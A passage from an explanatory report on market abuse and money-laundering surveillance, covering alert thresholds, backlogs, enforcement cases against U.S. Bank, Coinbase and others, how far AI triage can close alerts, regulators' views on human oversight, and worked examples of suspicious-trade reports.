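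A money-laundering analyst examines payments and a market abuse analyst examines orders and prices, so 100 alerts may be more work in one job than in the other. In both jobs, the average time per alert is the hours worked divided by the number of alerts. A firm can calculate this in an afternoon from its own figures. It should probably also time a sample of reviews, because the average doesn't show how long analysts spend on the alerts they close fastest.

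### Alert thresholds and staffing

A firm short of time can raise the thresholds at which its software produces alerts. If the invented firm halved its alerts to 600 a day, the average review time would double to 7.2 minutes. The alerts it gave up might include very few of the 60 reportable cases if the software ranked trades well, but would include about 30 if it ranked them no better than chance.

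The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a paper on money-laundering controls, describes the same trade-off for statistical models. A lower threshold catches more of the cases worth investigating but adds false positives. The paper's example of a target is catching 95% of such cases. With that target, a firm with 60 reportable cases a year would accept missing three of them, which may be reasonable, but the firm needs to know that it has made that choice.

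In market abuse surveillance, how far back a rule looks has a similar effect. Extending the seven-day rule from the earlier example to 14 days would catch more insiders, but it would also roughly double the rule's alerts, because about as many clients with no inside information buy in the earlier week as in the later one. JD Supra's *FCA Reveals Common Weaknesses*, a summary of the regulator's findings, lists look-back periods among the settings that firms need to get right. These periods should reflect how long inside information might exist before publication. The summary also warns against using one threshold for all instruments, because it may be too high for some and give analysts too many false positives from others.

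U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle. The case concerns money laundering and related crimes, not market abuse. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate, part of the bank's software scored each transaction for how unusual it was. The bank reviewed a fixed number of the resulting alerts each month, and it cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. It also capped the alerts from six of its 22 detection rules, the ones that typically produced the most. As early as 2005, staff acknowledged that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators.

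The bank usually justified reviewing fewer scored alerts by saying that its detection rules were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would have been a sensible reason to move investigators from scored alerts to alerts from the rules if the bank hadn't also capped the most productive rules.

The case is unusually informative because the bank measured what it was missing. From 2007 it did below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed a sample of the activity just under the limits. In 2009 they had tested 47 items by October, and 17 of them (36%) had led to a SAR, though the internal memo that gave these numbers put the share at 26%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported rates between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an average of 50% for that year.

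These rates apply only to activity just below the thresholds, and the share worth reporting would probably have been lower further down. Still, if half of the unread items deserve a report, a bank is far from the point where more review stops being useful. Staff who wanted to lower the thresholds could not, because there was nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but the analysis behind this claim used a small sample in which fewer than half did.

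A new head of anti-money-laundering compliance later ordered an end to the limit on scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a minimum score, which staff had set to produce about 500 alerts a month. The workload hardly changed, although the threshold was now nominally based on risk. Anyone judging a firm's thresholds therefore needs to know how it chose them, and has reason for suspicion if the number of alerts closely matches what the team can handle.

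The bank later went back over several six-month periods and generated more than 24,000 alerts on transactions it had failed to review. It filed 2,121 late SARs on more than $700 million of transactions, and 1,528 of them came from reviews of the alert limits. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million, and U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges. In 2020, when FinCEN penalised Michael LaFontaine, a former executive of the bank, it added that the bank had too few people to review even the reduced number of alerts.

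The 50% rate should not be applied to market abuse, where the trading pattern alone is less often enough for a report. Firms also fit market abuse alerts to the staff they have, however. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Market Abuse Thematic Review* (2021), based on detailed assessments of six firms, found that some had changed their alert settings to reduce volumes because they lacked staff. Some let staff switch alerts off or change thresholds without giving a reason or getting a second person's approval. All six needed more resources for surveillance.

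The Irish regulator also noted that the number of transactions reported to it had risen every year since 2018, while the number of STORs had fallen by almost 30%. It thought firms' surveillance might not have kept up with their trading. The two trends alone cannot prove this, but a firm that sees the same pattern in its own figures has good reason to review activity that falls below its alert thresholds.

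### Backlogs and the duty to report without delay

Suppose the invented firm extends its look-back period to 14 days, and the rule goes from producing 300 of the firm's 1,200 daily alerts to producing 600. The total rises to 1,500 a day. With the same staff working at the same pace, 300 alerts go unread each day, and after 20 days 6,000 are waiting. Clearing them would take the whole team five days if no new alerts arrived.

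New alerts keep arriving, so the backlog grows. If the analysts take the oldest alerts first, an alert that arrives on day 20 waits about five working days. After a year, 75,000 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits about three months. Bringing the volume back down to 1,200 alerts a day would stop the backlog from growing, but the team would have no spare time to reduce it. The firm needs 15 analysts to keep up with 1,500 alerts a day, and 18 to also clear the first 6,000 within another 20 days. If it keeps 12 analysts and requires them to finish each day's alerts, the average review time falls to 2.9 minutes.

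The rules push firms to have people analyse alerts, which takes time, but also to report suspected abuse quickly. An analyst who spends an hour on one alert uses the time available for nearly 17 others. If even one alert in 5,000 should be reported, the backlog after a year contains about 15 reportable cases, and the suspects may keep trading in the meantime.

A three-month backlog looks like a breach even if each report goes out on the day its alert is read, because firms must have effective systems for detecting abuse and should analyse orders as quickly as practicable. A firm might argue that none of those 15 reports is late, since the duty to report without delay begins with a reasonable suspicion and nobody can suspect anything from an alert they have not read. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it would let a firm postpone its duty by hiring fewer analysts, which no regulator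 is likely to accept. In the United States, the 30-day limit for filing a SAR runs from when the firm detects the facts behind it, and it is debatable whether an unread alert counts as detection.

A firm that cannot read every alert promptly should at least read the most worrying ones first, but the rest may then never be read. U.S. Bank used what it called triage for some alerts on wire transfers. In June 2013 its software flagged more than 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. A firm that is not going to read certain alerts would do better to decide that openly and test the result, for instance through a documented policy of automatic closure.

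Hiring many people at once has its own problems. Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by the end of 2021. The alerts came from monitoring for money laundering and other suspicious transactions, not market abuse. White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million Settlement* attributes the backlog to rapid growth, failure to predict or manage alert volumes, and a shortage of compliance staff. With the New York regulator's involvement, Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors in early 2022 to clear the backlog.

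An audit firm then checked about 73,000 alerts that three contractors, presumably staffing companies, had cleared. More than half failed the quality check, according to Mondaq's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures*. One contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled, and another on 73% of a sample of one kind of alert. A failed check means the review was inadequate; it doesn't necessarily mean a crime was missed. But the exchange had to have thousands of alerts reviewed again, so it had made much less progress than it appeared to.

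Too little time per alert may not have been the main cause. A backlog of 100,000 alerts shared among 1,000 people is 100 each, or one day's work at the invented firm. The law firm Willkie (2023) lists the reasons given in the regulator's order as insufficient oversight, inadequate training and poor quality control. A firm with a backlog should therefore check the first few hundred alerts that new reviewers close before it gives them thousands more. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase* (2023) notes that Coinbase did not tell the regulator about the problems until July 2022, although it had agreed in February to report such problems as they arose.

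### Reviews that find nothing

Time pressure may also lead analysts to close alerts using a quick test. The FCA's *Market Watch 69*, a newsletter for firms on market abuse, criticises firms that escalated an alert only if they found an obvious link between the client and the company or the source of the inside information. An analyst using that test would close the alert on the dentist from the earlier example in seconds. The FCA does not say that a lack of time caused this practice, but a firm whose analysts have three minutes per alert should check whether they do the same.

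In one market abuse case, the London broker Sigma Broking had no alerts to review. In December 2014 the firm opened a desk for spread bets and contracts for difference, which are both ways to bet on share prices. The desk executed 1,911 trades in the first quarter of 2015 and 5,757 in the first quarter of 2016. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), surveillance was entirely manual, without even a spreadsheet to track it, and the compliance department had one employee.

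If that employee had spent six hours a day checking the desk's trades, the time available for each trade would have fallen from about 12 minutes to just under four within a year. But the employee believed that the desk did its own surveillance, and the two people the employee named as responsible both denied that they were. More hours would have achieved little until somebody accepted responsibility for the checks.

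Sigma filed no reports of suspected market abuse between December 2014 and August 2016. When it reviewed the desk's trades in February 2017, it found 97 suspicious trades or orders that it had missed at the time and that should have led to 24 reports, according to A&O Shearman's *FCA takes enforcement action against broker for market abuse identification and reporting failures*. The desk's brokers had little reason to raise suspicions, because they had no salary and kept up to 60% of the net revenue from their clients. A senior trader asked them in May 2015 to report suspicious trades in writing, but they did so only eight times after that. The FCA fined the firm £531,600.

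Canaccord Genuity, a US broker-dealer, had surveillance, but its staff could not keep up with the output. In March 2026 FinCEN fined it $80 million, then a record for a broker-dealer under the main US anti-money-laundering law. The failures involved suspicious securities trading, so they are closer to market abuse work than those at U.S. Bank or Coinbase. BNN Bloomberg's *Canaccord Genuity fined record US$80 million in U.S. over compliance lapses* (2026) reports that the firm failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports (SARs) between 2019 and 2022, covering thousands of questionable transactions.

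Three employees with no previous anti-money-laundering experience reviewed most of Canaccord Genuity's surveillance reports, which were lists of trades to check. Many of the lists came daily and were very long. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Update*, staff filtered them by hand to make them manageable, and in many cases nobody meaningfully reviewed them. Global Relay's *Canaccord Genuity fined record $80m by US regulators* quotes FinCEN's finding that many lists had not led to "a single escalation of potentially suspicious activity" in several years, and that neither of the two responsible officers had asked why.

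A firm can spot a failing rule or review process by comparing the number of alerts with the number of escalations, without reading any trades. If only one alert in 5,000 deserves a report, a detection rule that produces 5,000 alerts a year might well go a year without a reportable case. But the invented firm's analysts wrongly escalate 1% of false positives, so they would still escalate about 50 of those alerts. If a rule produces thousands of alerts and no escalations for years, either the rule is useless or nobody is really reviewing its alerts.

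## Which decisions to leave to software and which to a person

A firm that gets more alerts than its analysts can properly read can leave part of the work to software. Closing alerts is the riskiest decision to hand over, because no later step recovers an alert that software has closed unread. Having a person approve every report takes little work by comparison, but that person sees only what the software has passed on.

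### Five ways to divide the work

The table compares five arrangements, from least to most automated, at the invented firm from the previous section. The firm gets 300,000 alerts a year, and 60 of them deserve a report. Where software decides which alerts to close, it is assumed to keep 90% of the reportable cases.

| Arrangement | What a person reads | Reportable cases a year that no person at the firm reads | Error it mainly lets through |
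|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every alert | 1,200 alerts a day | None | Abuse that a hurried analyst misses |
| Software ranks the alerts and a person reads all of them | 1,200 alerts a day, with most time spent on the top ones | None | Abuse that the software ranks low and an analyst skims |
| Software closes some alerts and a person reads the rest | 120 alerts a day | 6 | Abuse that the software closes |
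| Software investigates and drafts, and a person only signs | Draft reports | 6 | Abuse that the software closes |
| Software files unaided | Nothing | 60, of which the software reports 54 | Abuse that the software closes, and unfounded reports |

If a person reads every alert, the firm clearly meets the legal requirement for human analysis, and an analyst may notice something that no detection rule covers. But the firm's 12 analysts then have only 3.6 minutes per alert, and if they catch 80% of the reportable cases at that pace, they miss 12 cases a year. A small firm with 35 alerts a day can review each one properly and has little reason to automate more.

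Ranking leaves every decision with a person but changes how long each one takes. Suppose the analysts spend 20 minutes on each of the 120 alerts that the software ranks highest. They then have a little under two minutes for each of the other 1,080. If the top tenth contains 90% of the reportable cases, the analysts give 54 cases a year a decent review and only glance at the other six. A glance may not be worth much, particularly if the analyst knows that the software ranked the alert low, but it still gives someone a chance to notice a reportable case. Whenever an analyst escalates a low-ranked alert, the firm also gets evidence that the ranking was wrong, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

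When software investigates alerts and drafts the reports, the approver has far less to read. If it drafts reports on 54 of the 60 reportable cases and, wrongly, on one in every thousand false positives, it will produce about 354 drafts a year, 300 of them unfounded. An approver who spent an hour on each would need about 354 hours, roughly 2% of the time the firm's analysts now spend on alerts. A good approver would reject most of the unfounded drafts, sparing the clients named in them from being wrongly reported.

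The approver cannot recover the six reportable cases that never became drafts. The share of reportable cases that the firm files is the share the software keeps multiplied by the share of those the approver accepts. If the approver wrongly rejects 5% of the sound drafts, the firm files about 51 reports instead of 54. A final sign-off can therefore prevent unfounded reports, but it can only lower the number of justified ones, however careful the approver is.

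A firm with so few reports to read has almost no reason to let the software file unaided. Doing so would save those 354 hours and the days a draft spends waiting for approval, but the firm would send the regulator 300 unfounded reports a year, equal to about 8% of all the STORs the FCA received in 2025. The legal objections to filing without human analysis also apply.

### What automatic closure gains and loses

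Software can save analysts a lot of time by closing alerts. If it closes 90% of them, the invented firm's analysts have 120 a day left to read and can spend 36 minutes on each instead of 3.6. That is enough time to read the account file, listen to a recorded call and look up the client's employer. The analyst reviewing the alert about the engineering shares would probably find the client's tie to the bidder. But if the software passes on only 90% of the reportable cases, it closes six a year that no person ever sees.

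This exchange is worthwhile only if the analysts were missing enough cases before. Suppose that with 36 minutes per alert they recognise 99% of the reportable cases they see. They then catch about 53 a year. Analysts who read every alert, at 3.6 minutes each, catch more only if they recognise more than 89% of reportable cases. If they recognise 80%, they catch 48, and the firm would find more abuse by letting software close most of its alerts. If they recognise 95%, they catch 57, and the firm would find less abuse with automatic closure. A firm can't tell which case applies to it unless it has measured its analysts as well as the software.

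The reduction in wasted work is larger. Analysts who wrongly escalate 1% of the false positives they read would escalate about 300 a year instead of 3,000, and roughly 15% of escalated alerts would warrant a report instead of 2%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because software closes the easiest false positives first and the rest look more like abuse.

This assumes that the firm keeps its analysts. At the old pace of 3.6 minutes per alert, 120 alerts take 7.2 hours, so two people could handle them and the firm could let the other ten go. It would then have a lower wage bill, but it would miss six reportable cases a year and the remaining reviews would be no better. Comparing the number of analysts before and after automation helps test the claim that it will free them for difficult cases.

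The best argument for automatic closure is that it lets a firm search for abuse more widely. In the earlier example, doubling a rule's look-back period raised the firm's volume from 1,200 alerts a day to 1,500. Suppose the extra alerts include 15 more reportable cases a year, for a total of 75. If software closes 90% of all alerts but passes on 90% of the reportable cases, analysts still have almost 29 minutes for each remaining alert, and they see 67 or 68 reportable cases a year, compared with the 60 in the firm's alerts before the change. A firm gets this benefit only if it loosens some of its thresholds when it automates closure.

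Firms have always closed cases automatically, in the sense that a trade just below an alert threshold never reaches a person. This weakens any objection in principle to letting software close cases. A model that keeps nine in ten reportable cases is also far better than a threshold that someone raised to suit staffing levels. But the closing software loses some cases on top of those the detection rules miss. If the rules catch 70% of the abuse in the firm's orders and the software keeps 90% of that, 63% reaches a person.

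The six lost cases are also unlikely to be a random selection, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model treats small purchases in large companies as harmless, an insider who makes only such purchases will go undetected for as long as the firm runs that model. A tired analyst misses whatever arrives that afternoon, but a colleague may catch the same client next time.

Training can build in such gaps. A model that learns from past cases needs them labelled as suspicious or not, but nobody knows which ones truly were. The Dutch Banking Association lists the substitutes banks use in money-laundering work: whether staff escalated the case internally, whether the bank filed a report, and whether it ended the relationship with the client. The association warns that there is "no gold standard" among them. The problem is at least as bad for insider dealing, where the outcome of a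 report is seldom known. If a firm's analysts used to close every alert that showed no obvious link between client and company, a model trained on their decisions will probably close such alerts too.

A cautious firm would therefore let software close an alert only if the software can verify the innocent explanation from complete data. Software can confirm that two alerts concern the same order, that a wrong price in the data feed set off an alert, or that a client has bought the same amount of the same share on the first of every month for three years. It cannot confirm that a client's first purchase of shares in an engineering company was lucky, because that depends on what the client knew. A firm that follows this limit will have software close fewer than 90% of its alerts, perhaps far fewer, and should use software to rank the rest.

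### How well AI triage works in practice

Trade surveillance still runs mostly on static rules and simple statistical thresholds, according to *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), though the paper states this as background and includes no survey of firms. The FCA has encouraged newer methods. In 2024 it held an event where firms and technologists explored how AI could detect manipulation spread across several trading venues, according to A-Team Insight.

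The regulator also uses software for triage. Its tools scan about 100,000 websites a day for possible scams and sort the results, according to A-Team Insight's account of a 2023 speech. Mistakes are easier to correct in this task than in closing alerts, because a scam site that the software misses one day may turn up in the next day's scan. An alert about a purchase before a takeover is usually not reviewed again once it is closed.

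Banks have taken automation further in money-laundering work. The Dutch Banking Association describes how its members' monitoring can work: rules and models produce alerts, a separate model for "noise reduction/triage" can then sift them, and the case handling that follows may be partly automatic. The association stresses that analysts, not automated systems, currently decide whether to file reports with the Dutch financial intelligence unit, and that their involvement is meaningful.

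This statement is reassuring about unfounded reports, but it does not cover the decision not to file. A triage model that removes alerts before case handling makes that decision for each one. When a firm gives a similar assurance about market abuse, it is useful to ask who closes the alerts that never become draft reports.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system that retrieves evidence about each money-laundering alert before a large language model assesses it. The paper compared this system with ordinary rules and thresholds, conventional machine learning, and a language model working alone from limited context. The rules caught 78% of the truly suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. The full system caught 75%, and its reported scores imply that a little over half of the alerts it escalated were suspicious.

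For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would escalate 78 along with about 350 false positives, and the full system would escalate 75 along with about 70. That is a large reduction in false positives for three more missed cases. The language model can't be credited with all of it, because the model alone did worse than conventional machine learning methods on the paper's combined measure of missed cases and false positives. Access to evidence seems to matter a great deal, which is a disadvantage for a surveillance product that has data on orders and prices but no emails or account files. Both the rules and the full system missed more than a fifth of the suspicious alerts, so both fall well short of the 90% in the invented example.

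The trade-off was worse in a cybersecurity test. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) had language models read alerts about possible network attacks and decide whether an analyst should see them. The models closed about 90% of the false positives, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three. But they also closed so many real alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the earlier detection stage had caught no longer reached the analysts.

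That is a loss of 31% to 44%. At the same rates, the invented firm would lose between 19 and 26 of its 60 reportable cases a year instead of six. The detection stage found only 53% of the attacks, and the models' triage cut the share reaching an analyst to between 30% and 37%. A manager who looked only at the queue would have seen a tenth as many false positives and might well have called the project a success.

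The researchers then let a model close an alert only if it gave its decision a confidence of at least 0.9 and rated the risk below 0.9. All other alerts went to an analyst. For the model that had lost 17 attacks, this recovered six but added 4.6 false positives a day. The restricted model still removed about three-quarters of the false positives. A confidence limit therefore helps, but the model still wrongly closed the alerts for 11 of the 39 attacks with high confidence.

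These rates may not hold for market abuse. A network attack leaves traces in computer logs, but insider dealing depends on what a person knew, which is probably harder for software to judge without the client's messages. On the other hand, one of the models was lightweight, and stronger models may wrongly close fewer real cases. Across the two experiments, software that closed a high share of false positives also closed anywhere from a few real cases to nearly half of them. A firm buying such a product needs to see both rates, measured on its own kind of alerts.

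*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), another cybersecurity paper, describes a more realistic test. The system receives a single alert and can search a live store of records for supporting evidence before it decides, much as an analyst would. A firm could test surveillance software similarly by replaying old alerts with the account files and messages that were available at the time. Supplying only evidence that someone had already picked out would make the software look better than it is.

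### Interactive Brokers (UK)

A firm can fail to oversee its own alerts even without AI. In January 2018 the FCA fined Interactive Brokers (UK), the London arm of a US online broker, £1,049,412 for inadequate systems for detecting and reporting market abuse between February 2014 and February 2015. The London firm had five compliance staff and relied on a sister company in the United States to review its clients' trades.

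The sister company ran surveillance software for the whole group. Each day the software reported the customers who ranked highest on several measures, and one of these reports listed 40 customers (Clifford Chance, 2018). A fixed-length list works like automatically closing the case of everyone ranked below the cutoff. The customer who ranks 41st does not appear, however suspicious the trade, and on a quiet day the list still has 40 names. If a list ranks customers across an international group, a London client could make a very suspicious profit and still not be near the top.

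The FCA accepted that the firm was entitled to use the group's systems, as Pinsent Masons (2018) note, but found that it had not taken adequate steps to check that they caught potential abuse by its own clients. The London firm had contributed too little to the design and settings of the reports and had not tested them. It also did not check the quality of the American team's reviews or make sure that the reviewers had adequate training, according to Finextra's *FCA slaps Interactive brokers with £1m+ fine for post-trade failings*.

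Interactive Brokers UK reported no suspicious transactions related to insider dealing to the FCA, according to Sharecast's *FCA slaps £1m fine on Interactive Brokers UK*. The lack of reports should have worried someone at the London firm, since a broker with many active clients would expect at least an occasional case. Clifford Chance says the FCA saw no evidence that the board or senior managers had questioned whether the firm's policy met UK requirements. The firm contested the proposed findings before the committee that decides such cases, KYC360 reports.

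The firm needed someone with the authority to ask why the lists had 40 names and to reread a sample of the reviews that had found nothing. Having a person in London sign every report would have changed very little, because the American team passed on few suspicions, if any.

A firm that replaces a team abroad with a vendor's AI model has the same duties but less evidence of why alerts were closed. It can ask a reviewer in another office why she closed an alert, and she may remember, but a model may produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer. The rules that applied to Interactive Brokers covered only transactions. Since July 2016 firms have also had to monitor orders, so they now have more work to delegate and check.

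### What supervisors expect

UK supervisors have not told firms which surveillance decisions need a person. The FCA has long said that it will not write special rules for AI and that existing duties apply. Its paper *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing programmes for firms. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists the paper's three main areas as consumers' interests, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

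Market abuse surveillance is not one of these areas, so a compliance officer has to work out what the paper means for alerts, and the relevant part is governance. A media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. All three would have been familiar to Interactive Brokers in 2018. Latham & Watkins expect closer supervision of how firms use AI and advise them to have evidence ready. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports similar warnings from lawyers, who refer to failings at more than 200 firms.

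On 24 November 2026 the FCA followed with a page on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. Software that investigates alerts and drafts reports would fit this description. The FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. If such software closes a case that deserved a STOR, the firm is responsible for the missed report, whoever built the software, but this does not settle how closely a person has to supervise the software.

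The FCA came closer to that question in a review of how the most capable AI models are used to defend against cyberattacks. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists human approval for higher-risk actions among the safeguards in the review, and firms told the FCA that human oversight remained critical. The principle is sensible, but applying it depends on which action counts as higher-risk. Reporting a client to the regulator is the riskier action for the client, but closing an alert is riskier if the aim is to catch market abuse, because nobody looks at the case again.

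The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, has a similar gap if applied to surveillance. It sets out five levels of autonomy, which HSF Kramer reproduce. At the fourth level, a person approves key steps while the AI acts, for instance by signing off on a transfer that the AI has prepared. At the fifth, the person only observes. Software that drafts reports for signature looks like the fourth level, but approval is a weaker safeguard for reports than for transfers. A customer who is expecting a transfer notices if the AI never prepares it, whereas a compliance officer does not notice a report that the software never drafted.

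The review was not written with surveillance in mind, so applying its scale there calls for care. Freshfields (2026) reads the review as preparing firms and the regulator for a time when customers and firms delegate tasks to AI instead of just getting help from it, and notes that human oversight and accountability become much more complex as that happens.

### Supervising outcomes instead of single decisions

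Some firms doubt that a person should have to approve each action an AI takes. The Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025 and published a summary in February 2026. Participants said the rise of agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", a person who reviews or approves a system's actions as it works. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the whole system's output. They also thought it was no longer workable to check the most complex models by understanding how they turn inputs into outputs.

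There is a good case for judging both people and software by how much abuse the firm catches, since that is what matters to the market. An analyst who has 3.6 minutes for an alert provides weak protection, even though every file shows a human decision. A supervisor learns more from the amount of abuse caught than from whether an analyst opened each alert. Testing can also expose a type of case that software closes every time, which an analyst working through the queue would never see. Suppose hurried analysts miss 12 cases a year, but the firm misses only seven once software closes most of the alerts and the same analysts take longer over the rest. Requiring a person to review every alert would then leave more abuse undetected.

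A surveillance team rarely finds out what the right answer was. A bank that uses a model to grant loans learns within a few years which borrowers failed to repay, but a broker whose software closes an alert on an insider may never discover the mistake. At the invented firm, the software closes 270,000 alerts a year, of which six, or one in 45,000, are reportable. A random sample of 1,000 closed alerts would have only about a 2% chance of containing one. Finding none might reassure the board, but it would be very weak evidence that the software works. The firm would have to create cases with known answers or choose its samples cleverly, and either method would mainly test for the kinds of abuse that the testers thought of.

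Outcomes are also averaged over many reports, while a STOR concerns one person. If 95% of a firm's reports are sound, that does not help a client it wrongly reports. The legal threshold also depends on the individual case, since reasonable suspicion has to rest on the facts of the particular order or trade. The participants in the Bank's discussion came from regulated firms, which would save money if supervisors asked for fewer human reviews. They may still be right, but the summary records their views without committing the Bank to them.

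A person should decide on each report individually, because a report names someone and there are few enough for a person to read each one properly. A large firm closes too many alerts for a person to review each one that way, so it has to supervise closures mostly by their results, even though these are the hardest results to see. That is a good reason to automate closure slowly, starting with alerts whose innocent explanation the software can verify.

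Analysts should probably spend some of the time that software saves on reviewing the alerts it closed. The invented firm has 18,000 analyst hours a year and would need about 354 to approve every draft report with care. If it spends most of the rest on alerts the software kept and none on those it closed, it will learn a lot about its false positives without finding out what abuse it misses.

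## What an analyst can verify before signing a report

An analyst can usually establish what a client did, but seldom why. The firm's systems record when an order arrived and at what price it traded, but not what the client knew, and the analyst cannot ask the client. If a language model drafted the report, the analyst also has to check it against the records.

### The template, section by section

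The STOR template attached to the European Commission's regulation has six sections. The table sorts their contents by how far a broker can check them.

| Section | The firm's records settle | The firm can check in part | Outside the firm's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting firm | Name and position of the person in charge, capacity in which the firm acted | Ties between the firm and the suspect | |
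| 2. Order or trade | Instrument, time, venue, price, volume, changes and cancellations | Who actually placed an online order, and from which country | Orders through other firms |
| 3. Suspicion | How the matter came to the firm's attention | Whether the facts fit the suspected offence | Intent, possession of inside information |
| 4. Suspect | Name, date of birth, address, account numbers | Employer and job, relationship with the issuer | Ties that nobody has declared |
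| 5. Background | Start of the client relationship, trading habits over 12 months | Other people involved | Wealth and trading elsewhere |
| 6. Attachments | Order records, confirmations, powers of attorney | Emails, recorded calls, press reports | Messages on private phones |

Section 2 has the most fields, and an analyst can copy nearly all of them from the order system. It requires the time zone, which is easy to get wrong because many systems store times in UTC, an hour behind London in summer. It also has a field for the person who placed the order, but for an online order the firm knows only whose login was used.

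The employment field in Section 4 requires only information the firm already holds, such as the account form, which may be years out of date. Another field covers the suspect's relationship with the issuer, the company whose shares are at issue. No field covers ties to a takeover bidder or its advisers, although these may matter more. Someone filling in the form mechanically could correctly leave the issuer field blank and never mention that the suspect works for the bidder's bank. That fact belongs in Section 3, under the reasons for suspicion.

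Emails and calls help an analyst only if the firm has usable copies of them. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), a head of surveillance at a US investment bank says that software transcribes clear recordings well but is no better than a person at transcribing very poor ones.

An insider may buy options or place a spread bet instead of buying the share. The firm can find these trades easily if its systems are connected, but 48% of the firms in the 1LoD survey had not linked any of their surveillance controls. In the same survey, 82% described their surveillance of market abuse that spans several products as basic or developing.

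Trades in other companies' shares are harder still to connect. Someone who knows of a bid for one company may buy shares in a similar one, hoping its price will rise too, which is known as shadow trading. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) tested whether a language model could pick out such companies from their mandatory disclosures, and it did no better than chance. When the US banks BB&T and SunTrust merged, for example, all the comparable banks' shares rose, however similar the model had judged them. The paper tested only one method, but an analyst should not treat a model's list of related companies as a complete search.

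A firm can almost never observe intent or inside knowledge. Section 3 of the template still requires it to specify whether the orders could constitute insider dealing, manipulation, or an attempt at either. The template has no field for innocent explanations or for what the firm could not check. The firm can include both in Section 5, which accepts any relevant information, but it can also complete every field without mentioning either.

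### A purchase two days before a takeover bid

In the first invented case, an analyst has 40 minutes to review a client's trades. The client bought 60,000 shares in a packaging company at £1.80 on a Tuesday in June, for £108,000. At 7:00 on Thursday a competitor announced a bid for the company. The client sold all the shares at £2.50 soon after the market opened, for a gain of £42,000.

In the first five minutes, the analyst opens the order record and the bid announcement. The order came in online from the client's own login at 09:42 UTC (10:42 in London). The announcement lists the bidder's bank and law firm.

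In minutes 5 to 12, the analyst checks the trading history, which shows 24 earlier purchases in the past 12 months, averaging £9,000, and none in this company. On Monday the client had sold all four of the account's other holdings to help pay for the shares. The purchase was 12 times the client's average. It would be only about eight times the average if the purchase itself were included, so the report should state how the firm calculated the average.

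From minute 12 to minute 19, the analyst looks for an innocent explanation of the timing. A newspaper's website reported the bid talks at 11:05 on Tuesday, 23 minutes after the order. The firm's research and the company's own announcements contain nothing that would have prompted a purchase. The client may have read a rumour on a message board that morning. The analyst finds no such post, though somebody could have deleted it. So far the case is no stronger than the earlier one involving the dentist.

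In minutes 19 to 25, the analyst reads in the account file that the client holds the account jointly with a spouse, a solicitor at the law firm that advised the bidder. The form is three years old, so the analyst checks the law firm's website, which still lists the spouse in the department that handles takeovers. Suspicion is reasonable from this point at the latest, because the analyst can explain how the information might have reached the client, and the trading fits that explanation.

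In minutes 25 to 34, the analyst finds no mention of the packaging company in the client's emails and recorded calls. But in an email from March, the client told the firm of a plan to replace several small holdings with one or two large ones. This partly explains Monday's sales and the size of the purchase, but not why the client chose that company or that day. The suspicion remains reasonable, though weaker than it seemed ten minutes earlier.

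From minute 34 to minute 40, the analyst checks for related trades and finds that neither the client nor the spouse traded options or spread bets at the firm. Two other clients bought the share that week, but both buy it regularly. The analyst then writes up the findings, including the March email.

When the compliance officer signs, the firm does not know whether the spouse worked on the bid, knew about it, or told the client, or whether the couple bought more shares through another broker. The regulator can ask the law firm who worked on the bid, but a broker that asked would risk tipping off the suspect. These gaps do not justify delaying the report, because the firm must send the regulator any relevant information it learns after filing. However, the Commission wanted the first version to include identifying details, such as dates of birth and account numbers, so that the regulator would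 not have to come back for them and risk compromising its investigation.

### Large orders cancelled after small trades

The second invented case concerns a small trading firm that sends orders through a broker's system. One morning the highest bid for a share is £4.01, and the broker's log shows this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:31:04 | Client enters an order to sell 2,000 shares at £4.03 |
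| 09:31:09 | Client enters an order to buy 40,000 at £4.00 |
| 09:31:10 | Client enters an order to buy 40,000 at £3.99 |
| 09:31:16 | The 2,000 shares sell at £4.03 |
| 09:31:17 | Client cancels both buy orders |

In the first six minutes, the analyst replays the morning's orders and finds the same sequence six times by 10:04. The client sold 12,000 shares in all, and entered and cancelled buy orders for 480,000. Selling at £4.03 instead of £4.01 earned the client an extra £240. The small gain does not clear the client, because the offence is the false signal, and the client may have done the same on other days.

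In minutes 6 to 11, the analyst considers whether the client was making a market. Market makers cancel orders constantly, but they usually quote similar amounts on both sides. This client's buy orders were 40 times the size of its sell orders, and its account file describes a business other than market making.

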